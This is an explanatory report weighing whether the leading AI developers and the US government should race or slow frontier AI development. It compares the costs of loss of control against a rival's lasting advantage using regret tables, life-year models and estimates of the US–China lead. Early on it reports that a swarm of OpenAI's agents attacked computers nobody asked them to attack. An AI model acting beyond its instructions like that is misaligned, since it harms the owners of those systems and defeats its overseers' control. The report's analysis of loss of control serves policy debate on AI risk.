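# Racing or holding back on AI: comparing the costs of being wrong

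## The choice and its two possible mistakes

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them. The leading ones are in the United States, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Each generation can do more than the last, and nobody has shown that the methods for controlling these systems will keep working as they become more capable. Whoever is ahead has to choose how fast to go, and can get it wrong in two ways. The leader can hurry and build something that people cannot control. Or it can hold back for safety and learn later that the danger was small, after a rival has gained a permanent advantage.

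In September 2026 this choice became a public dispute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on the AI industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Elon Musk also agreed, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports him adding that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed* (Chitwood, 2026) reports President Trump's answer that whoever wins AI wins, and that the only guardrail it needs is a strong and smart president. China's response, summarized as "Cold War tactic" in the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants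 calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, left it doubtful whether a rival would slow down too.

### Who chooses, and among what

The US government and the leading AI laboratories both face this choice, but they have different rivals. The government's rival is China. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes an administration that wants minimal regulation because it sees AI leadership as a geopolitical contest. A laboratory's nearest rival is usually another American laboratory. If Anthropic slows down and loses customers to OpenAI, the United States may lose nothing. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, concludes that the companies "cannot slow down alone". Truthout's *Trump Claims the Only AI "Guardrail" Needed Is Himself* reports that Turner has instead appealed to governments for a safety agreement.

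Racing means developing frontier AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of a rival or overtake it. Restraint means deliberately developing it more slowly than one could, whether slightly or much more slowly.

The mildest option is pacing, which slows the growth of AI capability without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. By the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) had proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors. One version would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model for that work, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic also said it had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Holding back a finished model, as Musk suggested, falls outside pacing. ChinaTalk's *If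 US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that a laboratory can keep a model from the public for months while its own capabilities grow as fast as before.

A pause temporarily stops the development of more capable AI. A country or company can pause alone and be the only one to lose ground, or it can pause together with its rivals. An older paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, examines how developers could stop jointly when one of them discovers a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think slowing down is far too little, and Common Dreams reports on their bill to permanently outlaw superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can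 get* that OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman would not ban it, but want the laboratories to agree on how capable it may become, with safeguards in place before each increase.

The US government has adopted none of this. Companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026 and to set up minimum internal controls within another month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments cover supervision and don't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear what they will do about AI.

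### How hard is alignment?

Whether racing or restraint is the mistake depends on two things nobody knows yet. The first is the difficulty of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Alignment is "hard" if it would probably fail at full development speed, and "easy" otherwise. The worst form of failure is loss of control, an irreversible outcome in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer stop them.

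That definition includes speed because a company that can't solve a problem in a hurry might solve it with two more years. A problem can also count as "easy" here and still be dangerous, since a failure rate of one in ten would qualify, and few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing. Truthout reports that a former Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 percent.

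Amodei says the odds of an AI disaster depend on how carefully developers train, inspect and hold back their models, and are not fixed like the odds in a throw of dice. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The blogger grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but disagrees with Amodei over whether good practice and moderate caution will be enough for much stronger ones. Turner is more pessimistic. He holds that nobody knows how to reliably give a new model its designer's priorities, and that severe misalignment is always possible.

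Good behaviour from current models can't settle this, because the dispute is about models that do not exist yet. But the dispute matters a great deal to the choice. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI cannot be built safely. So his preference for pacing over a pause rests partly on his view of alignment, and someone with Turner's view could accept the rest of Amodei's reasoning and still want a pause.

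### Does a lost lead stay lost?

The other unknown is what happens to a leader that falls behind. A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the frontrunner's current capability. The United States has a short lead over China. ChinaTalk starts with an estimate of about seven months from Epoch AI, a research institute, and adds two months because American companies often delay releasing their best models. It estimates that the lead would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not learn from American work.

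Falling a few months behind, which is ordinary in most industries, becomes more serious if the lead turns into lasting military, economic or political dominance that the loser cannot undo. Amodei takes that possibility seriously even while he asks for a slowdown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insists the slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he backs limits on chip exports to prevent this.

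The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an edge large enough for complete world domination. Mateusz, writing at the research group Convergence Analysis, identifies several claims in the usual case for racing: that AI could in principle give a superpower that kind of edge, that it would be good for the United States to have it, that the United States can get it soon enough to justify the effort, and that racing remains its best option even after rivals react. Someone can accept any of these claims and reject the next, though in debate people tend to present them as a single claim.

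The main reason to believe in a lasting advantage is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones. If that loop starts, a leader a few months ahead might improve so fast that rivals could never catch up. Mateusz replies that nobody knows what the loop requires or where its limits lie. He also doubts that superior power is enough, because the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose the governments it wanted. Its advantage over China is much smaller.

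These wars are good evidence that a country cannot dominate the world without intolerable losses. They are weaker evidence against a durable advantage, because a country can dominate trade or technology for generations without occupying anyone. If an American lead would not let the United States dominate China, a Chinese lead of the same size would probably not let China dominate the United States, and restraint would then be less risky than its opponents fear.

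### An example with invented numbers

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the comparison. A leader can either race or hold back, and each outcome is scored from 0, for loss of control, to 100, for the best outcome.

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 85 | 25 |
| **Restraint** | 60 | 60 |

When the leader races and alignment is easy, powerful AI arrives early, does what its developers intend, and leaves the leader in front. The score is 85 rather than 100 because haste still causes problems, such as misuse and economic disruption that society had little time to prepare for.

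When the leader races and alignment is hard, the likely result is loss of control. The score is above 0 because "hard" means that alignment will probably fail but could still succeed. If the leader has about a 70 percent chance of scoring 0 and a 30 percent chance of doing as well as in the easy case, the average is roughly 25.

The outcome is worth 60 when the leader holds back and alignment is easy. The AI works, but people wait longer for its benefits, and a rival may gain a durable advantage in the meantime.

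When the leader holds back and alignment is hard, safety work has time to catch up. The leader gets the same late but controllable AI, with the same risk from the rival, so the score is again 60. This score depends on the most optimistic assumptions in the table, that extra time solves the alignment problem and that no rival races ahead and loses control of its AI instead.

Regret measures a mistake by how much less the choice yields than the best available choice would have yielded in the same state of the world. If alignment is easy, the best choice is racing, at 85. Restraint yields 60, so its regret is 85 − 60 = 25. If alignment is hard, the best choice is restraint, at 60. Racing yields 25, so its regret is 60 − 25 = 35. The best choice in each state has a regret of zero, even though neither 85 nor 60 is a perfect outcome. A leader can make a mistake in this sense even after reasoning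 well from what it knows.

The table has columns for the difficulty of alignment but none for the durability of a lost lead, which is included in the value of 60 given to restraint. If a lost lead almost always became a durable advantage, and restraint were worth only 40 in both columns, the regret of restraint would rise to 45 and the regret of racing would fall to 15. Holding back would then be the worse mistake, even though nothing about alignment had changed. The two regrets are equal when restraint is worth 55, only five points below the figure in the table.

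### What "asymmetric" can mean

People who argue about how fast to develop AI often call the two mistakes asymmetric, but they can mean different things by it.

They may mean that the mistakes differ in size. In the example they do, at 35 points against 25.

They may mean that one mistake is more likely than the other, which is a separate matter. Suppose, again with an invented number, that the chance of alignment being hard is one in five. Racing then has an expected regret of 0.2 × 35 = 7 points, and restraint has one of 0.8 × 25 = 20 points. Restraining when alignment is easy is still the smaller mistake, but it has the higher expected regret because it is four times as likely.

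Or they may mean that the leader can recover from holding back needlessly but not from losing control of its systems. Yet either mistake can be recoverable or permanent. A leader that held back for no good reason can speed up again and may catch up, unless its rival has gained a durable advantage, which by definition the loser cannot undo. A leader that has lost control of its systems cannot try again, but racing can also go wrong in ways that leave time to react. By Amodei's account, for example, the attack by OpenAI's agents hurt no one and did minimal economic damage.

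Showing that one of these asymmetries holds does not show that the others do. Loss of control is permanent, but we can't infer from that how probable it is. Amodei's warning against letting authoritarian states build AI first is about how bad that outcome would be, not whether a slower America would bring it about. ChinaTalk addresses that likelihood, and concludes that limits on the inputs and methods of American companies would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. That conclusion doesn't establish how much harm losing the lead would cause.

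This report begins with the value of each outcome, how speed affects each risk, and a rule for choosing when people dispute the probabilities. It then covers how irreversible losses and the rival's response complicate the choice, and how long to hold back given both. Finally, it tests the reasoning against past decisions made under similar pressure and ends with what that reasoning supports.

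## Putting a value on each outcome

The scores in the invented example, from 0 for loss of control to 100 for the best outcome, were only guesses. To do better, a leader needs one unit for three very different losses. If AI systems escape control, people may die. If a rival gains a durable advantage, people may live worse lives under its dominance. And if AI arrives late, some people will die of diseases it could have cured. Years of life can measure all of these, as long as a good year counts for more than a bad one. Health economists compare treatments this way, using a unit called the quality-adjusted life year.

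### Bostrom's go/no-go test

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this unit to a simplified choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that if nobody ever builds it, the average person alive today will live another 40 years. If someone builds it and it works, medicine cures ageing and everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, so people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies immediately.

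Call the risk of that x. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, so that they had 60 left instead of 40, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or one third.

The general formula uses yearly death rates. Let m₀ be the rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. When the rate stays constant, average remaining life is one divided by the rate, so 40 years corresponds to 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

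x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

The fraction is the value of going without superintelligence divided by the value of a successful launch. If life after the launch is twice as good, the fraction halves. The cut-off then rises from one third to two thirds in the 60-year case, but only from 97 to about 99 percent in the 1,400-year case.

Bostrom concludes that launching superintelligence is more like risky surgery on a patient who will die without it than like Russian roulette. The status quo is dangerous too, since about 170,000 people die every day and humanity faces dangers besides AI. People who say that no gain could justify a one-in-ten chance of annihilation often compare racing with a status quo they assume is risk-free.

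The test is biased the other way when used to argue against pacing or a pause. It compares launching now with never launching, so it is relevant to the bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently. A leader that slows down delays the 1,400 years but doesn't give them up, and in Bostrom's models of delay, a short wait is often better than launching immediately.

Even as a test of "never", the 97 percent depends heavily on valuing future years of life as much as present ones. Many people care less about a year of life the further off it is. Bostrom's medium case discounts the future by 3 percent a year, which has the same effect in the formula as adding 3 percentage points to both death rates. The fraction becomes 0.0307/0.055, and the cut-off falls from 97 percent to 44 percent.

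The figure also refers only to a launch that kills everyone. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might spare many people, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher still. But it could also keep people alive in misery, and if that is worse than death, the tolerable chance is lower.

### Whose welfare counts

Bostrom's test counts only people who are alive now. He adopts this "person-affecting" perspective deliberately and leaves the alternative for future work. On this view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, and people who never come into existence have lost nothing. Extinction would then amount to about eight billion early deaths. That is terrible, but all of those people would eventually die anyway, so a large chance of postponing their deaths by centuries can outweigh a large chance of bringing them forward.

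Things look very different if future generations count, because extinction also prevents every life that would have followed. Suppose, as an illustration, that those later lives are worth F years for each person now alive, and that humanity would survive just as surely without superintelligence. The comparison becomes

(1 − x) × (1,400 + F) > 40 + F

and the cut-off is 1,360/(1,400 + F). With an invented F of 10,000 years, it drops from 97 percent to 12. With 100,000 years, it is just over 1 percent.

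The assumption that humanity would survive without superintelligence matters even more when future people count. If humanity otherwise had a 10 percent chance of dying out, and a successful launch removed that danger, the cut-off would approach 10 percent rather than zero as F grew.

Bostrom himself made the best-known argument for counting future lives. In a much earlier paper (Bostrom 2003), he argued that each year's delay in developing technology and settling space prevents an enormous number of worthwhile lives. He still concluded that standard utilitarians, who count all welfare equally whenever it occurs, should maximize the safety of technological development rather than its speed. His reason was that a delay would lose only a small part of a very long future, far less than extinction would.

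In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom attacks the newer paper because its calculation leaves out concern for future generations, which he shares. Bostrom does discuss people who care about others, but only about others who are already alive. He argues that the effects of such concern roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and grandchildren an earlier one for their grandparents'.

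Haggstrom also objects that the test measures well-being and ignores what people want. He expects the average person would think it crazy to be asked to accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a 1,000-year life. This is a guess, but it exposes a weakness in the surgery analogy, since a surgeon asks the patient before operating. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

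Bostrom states that he is considering only existing people and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Haggstrom calls the first statement a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the reckless policy that his numbers suggest. Bostrom wrote online, in reply to similar criticism, that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, and that it helps to work out the components one at a time. He also said it would be misleading to call a 97 percent risk "acceptable", since the simple test ignores so much.

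That is a reasonable defence of the paper as philosophy, but it doesn't make the 97 percent a good guide to policy, because a view that mixes the components won't give a cut-off halfway between theirs. Ten thousand years of later lives per living person is little more than seven times what each survivor can expect in Bostrom's model, and adding it was enough to lower the cut-off to 12 percent. Someone who gives future people even a modest weight will get an answer much closer to the cautious end.

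### Wealth and longer lives

Bostrom's test counts income only as part of the quality of life. The economist Jones (2023) models income directly in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that American Economic Review: Insights published in 2024. He supposes that AI would raise consumption growth from 2 percent a year to 10, but that adopting it carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. His cut-off for that risk has the same form as Bostrom's, which is one minus the ratio of the value of going without AI to the value of success.

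The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ (gamma). An additional $1,000, for example, adds less to a rich person's well-being than to a poor person's. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can grow without limit. It has an upper limit if γ is 2 or 3, however much consumption grows.

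Jones calculates these cut-offs, above which the risk is no longer worth taking:

| | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **γ about 1** | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| **γ = 2** | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| **γ = 3** | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The middle column has people refusing infinite wealth because of an 8 percent risk, which looks odd at first. Jones starts from American estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000, some six times what the average person consumes in a year. With γ at 2, this puts well-being today at 6 on a scale whose ceiling is 7, so infinite wealth can add only one point. If the alternative were no growth, that point would justify a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth of 2 percent would deliver half of the gain anyway, which lowers the acceptable risk to one in fourteen, or 7.1 percent.

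Longer lives have no such ceiling. Jones describes them as "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both concern how long people live. In his example, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. He also discounts the future by 1 percent a year, so the value of future years falls by 2 percent a year without AI and by 1.5 percent with it. The cut-off from longer lives alone is therefore 1 − 1.5/2, or 25 percent. When γ is 2 or 3, extra consumption raises it by only a few percentage points.

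So the case for accepting a large risk depends mostly on AI's medical benefits. On these figures, someone who expects AI to make people richer but not to extend their lives should accept a risk of at most 2 to 5 percent, unless they think the value of extra wealth declines unusually slowly as people get richer.

When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI doesn't lengthen lives, much as in the calculation with F. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, even when γ is 3, because future generations would live longer too and, if the birth rate stays the same, more people would be alive at any time. Counting future people therefore doesn't always favour caution when the only alternative is to go without AI for good. It favours caution much more reliably when people can have the same benefits later at a lower risk. Jones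 acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can't fall any further, and that calculations like his apply from that point on.

Jones also admits that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Bostrom's model does the same. Many people think extinction is worse, and if they are right, the cut-offs should be lower. Jones cautions that none of his results are predictions or prescriptions (Stanford GSB Insights, *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, 2024).

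### The price of a year's delay

If superintelligence would end ageing, each year of delay means losing the people who die in the meantime. At 170,000 deaths a day, that is about 62 million people, or about 0.75 percent of the world's population. Bostrom's formula implies a much larger loss of 2.5 percent, because it uses a constant death rate of one in 40 a year. That rate gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it puts too many deaths in the early years, since most people alive today will not die for decades.

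If a launch today carried a 20 percent risk (an invented figure), it would have an 80 percent chance of saving the people who would otherwise die during a year's delay. Waiting a year would therefore lower the chance of survival by 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6 percentage points. For people now alive, the delay is worth it if another year of safety work brings the risk below 19.4 percent. With Bostrom's death rate, the risk would have to fall below 18 percent.

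Delay does little harm by this measure, but it does some. Advocates of restraint who treat it as harmless are mistaken. They leave out the people who die waiting, and their assumption would justify further delay for any reduction in risk, however small, so a leader could go on waiting forever.

The same comparison can be made in money. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. A year's pause that lowered the risk by one percentage point would therefore be worthwhile for Americans even if it cost them a whole year's output. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up much less than this valuation would have justified. Jones estimates that it gave up about 4 percent of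 GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, when avoiding that risk would have been worth about $30,000 per person.

These averages hide a conflict of interest over how long to wait. Bostrom observes that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. A healthy 30-year-old will probably live through a ten-year wait for a safer system, but many 85-year-olds won't. Jones similarly argues that people with very little income have the most to gain from rapid growth. A government that thinks mainly of its younger and richer citizens will underestimate the harm of delay to everyone else.

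### How bad would a rival's dominance be?

Neither Bostrom nor Jones puts a value on losing to a rival. Bostrom remarks only that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but his unit can be extended to measure such a loss.

The values for defeat assume that the rival's AI works as the rival intends. If the rival loses control of it, that outcome belongs under loss of control, and scoring it as a defeat as well would count the same disaster twice. On the scale used here, 100 stands for 1,400 good years and 0 for immediate death. The following cases, with invented numbers, show what people in the losing country might face.

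| What the rival's dominance brings | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Repression halves the value of life for 50 years, then ends | (50 × 0.5 + 1,350) / 1,400 | 98 |
| Repression halves the value of life and never ends | 0.5 | 50 |
| The same, after a war that kills one person in four | 0.75 × 0.5 | 38 |
| Repression takes away nine-tenths of the value of life and never ends | 0.1 | 10 |
| The rival keeps the new medicine to itself, and repression halves the value of ordinary 40-year lives | (40 × 0.5) / 1,400 | 1 |

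Defeat can rate anywhere from a minor setback to nearly as bad as extinction. The last rating comes from a scale on which ordinary life today, with 40 years left and no repression, scores only 3. Anyone who finds that score absurdly low has equally good reason to distrust the scale and the 97 percent figure that comes from it.

People who fear defeat almost as much as extinction have a serious case, starting with the risk that defeat would be permanent. Past tyrannies ended because rulers died, soldiers refused to shoot, economies depended on people who could stop working, or a freer country abroad outcompeted them. Advanced AI could prevent a tyranny from ending in any of these ways. It could enforce a dead ruler's doctrine, control weapons that never disobey, do the work of people who strike, and watch everyone at once. If the regime's advantage lasted, no country abroad would be strong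 enough to help. People living under such a regime might be worse off than if they had died, in which case defeat would score below zero.

The risk of war strengthens this case, because a government that expects to lose its independence forever has a motive to attack while it still can, and its rival has a motive to strike first. Counting future generations doesn't weaken the argument. If permanent repression halves the value of every later life, it destroys half as much value as extinction would, however long the future is.

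The opposing case starts from the fact that people are still alive. A cure is expensive to discover but usually much cheaper to copy, so a winner could share its medicine at little cost and might find it hard to keep the medicine secret. The loss of wealth matters less than it seems if Jones is right that well-being has a ceiling. With γ at 2, people in a rich country that falls behind already have six-sevenths of the maximum well-being that consumption could give them.

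Repression can also end. If a regime had even a 1 percent chance of reforming each year, it would last 100 years on average. That is longer than most people live today but a small part of a 1,400-year life, so repression that halves the value of life would score about 96. Even a ruthless rival shares an interest in safety, because a ruling party that cares above all about staying in power has a strong reason to prevent an AI system from replacing it.

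A leader's loss from defeat also depends on how much better its own dominance would be than its rival's. If victory left power in the hands of one American company or one president, it might not deserve a score of 100, and the loss from defeat would be correspondingly smaller. The rival's citizens count too, unless a government decides that only its own people matter. Unlike extinction, which would benefit nobody, an AI that worked for the people of China would benefit more than a billion of them.

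How much weight each case deserves depends mainly on whether AI would make reform impossible, and no precedent settles that. The pessimists are right that the history of human dictatorships is a poor guide to a regime that no longer needs people's cooperation. But for defeat to be nearly as bad as extinction, the regime has to be lasting and also either extremely cruel, willing to withhold the medicine, or the product of a devastating war. None of these conditions follows merely from a rival being ahead. Treating defeat as equal to extinction without arguing for them is an error that can lead to the opposite decision.

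Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a year of restraint lowers the chance of loss of control by 10 percentage points and raises the chance of a rival's durable advantage by 15. The leader's own chance of success then falls by 5 percentage points. If success scores 100 and defeat scores 0, restraint loses 5 points, so racing is better. If defeat scores 50, the added chance of defeat contributes 7.5 points, and restraint is 2.5 points better. Deaths during the year's delay lower restraint's score by at most 0.75 points. Counting those deaths, the two choices are equal when defeat scores about 38, roughly the table's value for permanent repression after a war that kills a quarter of the population.

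## Estimating how much speed changes each risk

A leader choosing its speed needs to know how much that choice would change each risk, but people who argue about AI risk usually say only how high a risk is. Slowing down would make nobody safer if loss of control had a 50 percent chance at any speed. It would remove two-thirds of the danger if the chance were 3 percent at full speed and 1 percent at a slower one. The leader also needs to estimate how much its speed would change the chance of a rival gaining a durable advantage.

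### The break-even condition

Let C be the number of points that loss of control costs compared with success, and D the number that a rival's dominance costs. On the scale from 0 to 100, C is 100, and D is 100 minus the score for defeat. The expected score of either policy is

100 − (chance of loss of control × C) − (chance of rival dominance × D)

To compare racing with restraint, subtract one expected score from the other. Whatever the two have in common cancels out, including any risk that speed doesn't affect. Racing is the better choice if

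d × D > c × C

where d is how far racing lowers the chance of rival dominance and c is how far it raises the chance of loss of control. Restraint also makes people wait for the benefits of AI. If the wait costs W points, racing is better if

d × D + W > c × C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing lowers the chance of rival dominance by 20 percentage points and raises the chance of loss of control by 10. The added risk of losing control does 0.10 × 100 = 10 points of expected harm. Racing is better only if 0.20 × D is more than 10, where D is the harm from rival dominance, so D has to be more than 50 points. A year's delay does at most 0.75 points of harm by the earlier estimate, which lowers the threshold to about 46. Permanent repression that halves the value of life does 50 points of harm, so a leader who expects that from defeat should narrowly prefer racing. If the same repression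 ended after 50 years, it would do only 2 points of harm, and restraint would be clearly better.

The size of a risk still limits how much it can change. Racing can't lower the chance of rival dominance by 20 percentage points if that chance was only 12%. But someone who is very afraid of AI can still prefer racing if they think the danger hardly depends on speed.

### When the rival has the accident

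The example counted every extra chance of the rival finishing first as a chance of rival dominance. This overstates the risk of dominance, because a rival that finishes first could also lose control of its systems.

Suppose that holding back raises the chance of the rival finishing first by 20 points, and that the rival would lose control in a quarter of those cases. Restraint then adds 15 points of rival dominance and 5 points of loss of control. It also prevents 10 points of loss of control in the leader's laboratories, so the total risk of loss of control falls by 5 points. Racing is now the better choice if 0.15 × D is more than 0.05 × 100, which lowers the threshold for D from 50 to 33. Advocates of restraint therefore overstate its benefit if they count only accidents in their own country.

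A rival under less pressure may also take more care. Suppose it would finish first 20 percent of the time against a racing leader and 40 percent of the time against a restrained one. If the leader's restraint halves the rival's accident rate, from 25 percent to 12.5 percent, the rival's accidents add 5 percentage points to the risk of losing control in both cases, and the threshold goes back up to 50. Whether the rival would use the extra time to take more care depends on its strategy.

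Evidence about how careful China would be is thin. In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the firm's head of technology policy research, Kendra Schaefer, argues that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. The discussion also suggests, based on China's handling of Covid-19, that Beijing would close itself off after a major security incident rather than share what had happened. If so, other countries would learn little from a Chinese accident that could help them avoid another.

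### Measuring the lead

Restraint increases the chance of rival dominance mainly by shortening the lead, so the length of the lead matters. The seven-month lead used in ChinaTalk's estimate comes from Epoch AI, which combines the results of many tests into one index of capability. That figure is an average since 2023, and the lead has ranged from four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lead at six and a half months, and quotes President Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, who said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts".

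These backward-looking measurements count how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that there is also a forward-looking gap, the time China will need to reach today's American frontier. That is the lead as defined here, but nobody can measure it in advance because it depends on China's future computing power, its talent and how much AI speeds up its research.

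Forecasts of when China will catch up exist for one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose hacking ability alarmed Washington from April 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a co-founder of the Chinese company Zhipu AI promised a comparable model before the end of 2026, while the American think tank IAPS expected one in February 2027. These dates imply a lag of roughly eight to ten months.

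Another measurement suggests a shorter lead. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. Most leading Chinese companies release their models this way, though the best open model may not be Chinese. Public comparisons also leave out models that American companies have not released. A leader should plan for a range of perhaps four to ten months instead of relying on the average.

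### What slowing would do to it

The simplest calculation subtracts the slowdown from the lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei as reasoning that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will pull ahead. By this calculation, a seven-month lead allows a seven-month pause, or more than two years of work at three-quarters speed, which loses three months a year.

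This assumes that China would carry on at the same speed, which ChinaTalk disputes. Chinese companies gain a lot by staying close behind American ones, which ChinaTalk calls drafting, after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. They can train their models on the answers of stronger ones (distillation), adopt methods that American laboratories have already proven, buy the same training data months later for much less, or benefit from stolen secrets.

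To estimate how much this helps, ChinaTalk uses work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, which IFP calculates should put them about 13 months ahead, based on how capability has risen with computing power in the past. IFP also estimates, partly from distillation experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek, that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole shortens it somewhat more.

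The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap Epoch AI observes. This is reassuring, but it doesn't confirm both parts of the calculation, because the remainder would be just as close if IFP had overestimated the effects of compute and distillation by the same number of months.

IFP's figures can also be used to estimate the effect of a limit on compute. Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months of lead, if the relation holds across the whole range. If American laboratories gave up half of their compute, their lead before distillation would shrink from 13 months to just under 10. If distillation still erased half of that lead, about five months would remain. If it erased the full 6.5 months, about three would remain. Both results fit ChinaTalk's conclusion that such limits would probably not use up the whole lead.

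A complete American pause would be more dangerous. Chinese companies would catch up with the paused American companies in about seven months if they kept up their present pace, or in about 13 months if they had to rely entirely on their own compute and research. The actual time would probably be somewhere in between, because they could still learn from existing American models but would have no new ones to follow.

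Delaying releases might not shrink the American lead. If drafting speeds China up by six months, and American companies hold each model back six months longer, Chinese companies get their material six months later. The real gap then stays about the same and might even widen. A release delay gives companies time to find dangers to the public, but because it doesn't slow development, it does much less about a system that escapes control before release. Delaying releases may keep both d and c close to zero.

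These estimates could soon be out of date. IFP's comparison includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which they may lose, and American companies are trying to stop distillation. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's claim that early evidence shows its defences cutting the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. ChinaTalk doubts that this will last, because resellers give Chinese users access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and distillers can still see the code a model writes when its reasoning is hidden. If the defences hold, the American lead will probably grow, but China will also depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown will slow China less.

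Some Chinese companies may already be preparing for that. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese outlet's paraphrase, he thought distillation could keep closing the gap but would hardly let anyone overtake. He reportedly also wanted to avoid angering the White House, so the ban is weak evidence about the limits of copying. Still, the simple subtraction leaves out the possibility that a company that can follow quickly may be much slower once nobody is ahead of it.

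### What safety rules cost

Much of what critics call slowing down is far milder than giving up half of one's compute. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, estimates that laws making AI companies publish their safety policies, test their models for catastrophic abilities and protect whistleblowers add about 1 percent to the cost of training a model. He estimates that the next round of demands might add another 1 percent.

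Alexander estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, which he equates with a lead of one to two years. Paying for safety would reduce that ratio to about 9.8, which by his conversion would shorten the lead by only three to six days.

Chip exports matter far more. Alexander cites an IFP projection that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed the exports then under discussion. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028 that also depend on chip controls and distillation, although it has a commercial interest in keeping Chinese companies away from its models. Alexander adds that safety rules might even lengthen the lead, because the security measures used to contain an AI system also keep spies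 out.

Rohit Krishnan replies in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that the direct cost of safety rules understates their burden. Facebook's roughly 2,000 legal staff make up about 2.5 percent of its employees, but he thinks they strain the business far more than that share suggests. He expects safety rules to strain AI labs in the same way, by adding coordination work and legal uncertainty and by discouraging talented recruits.

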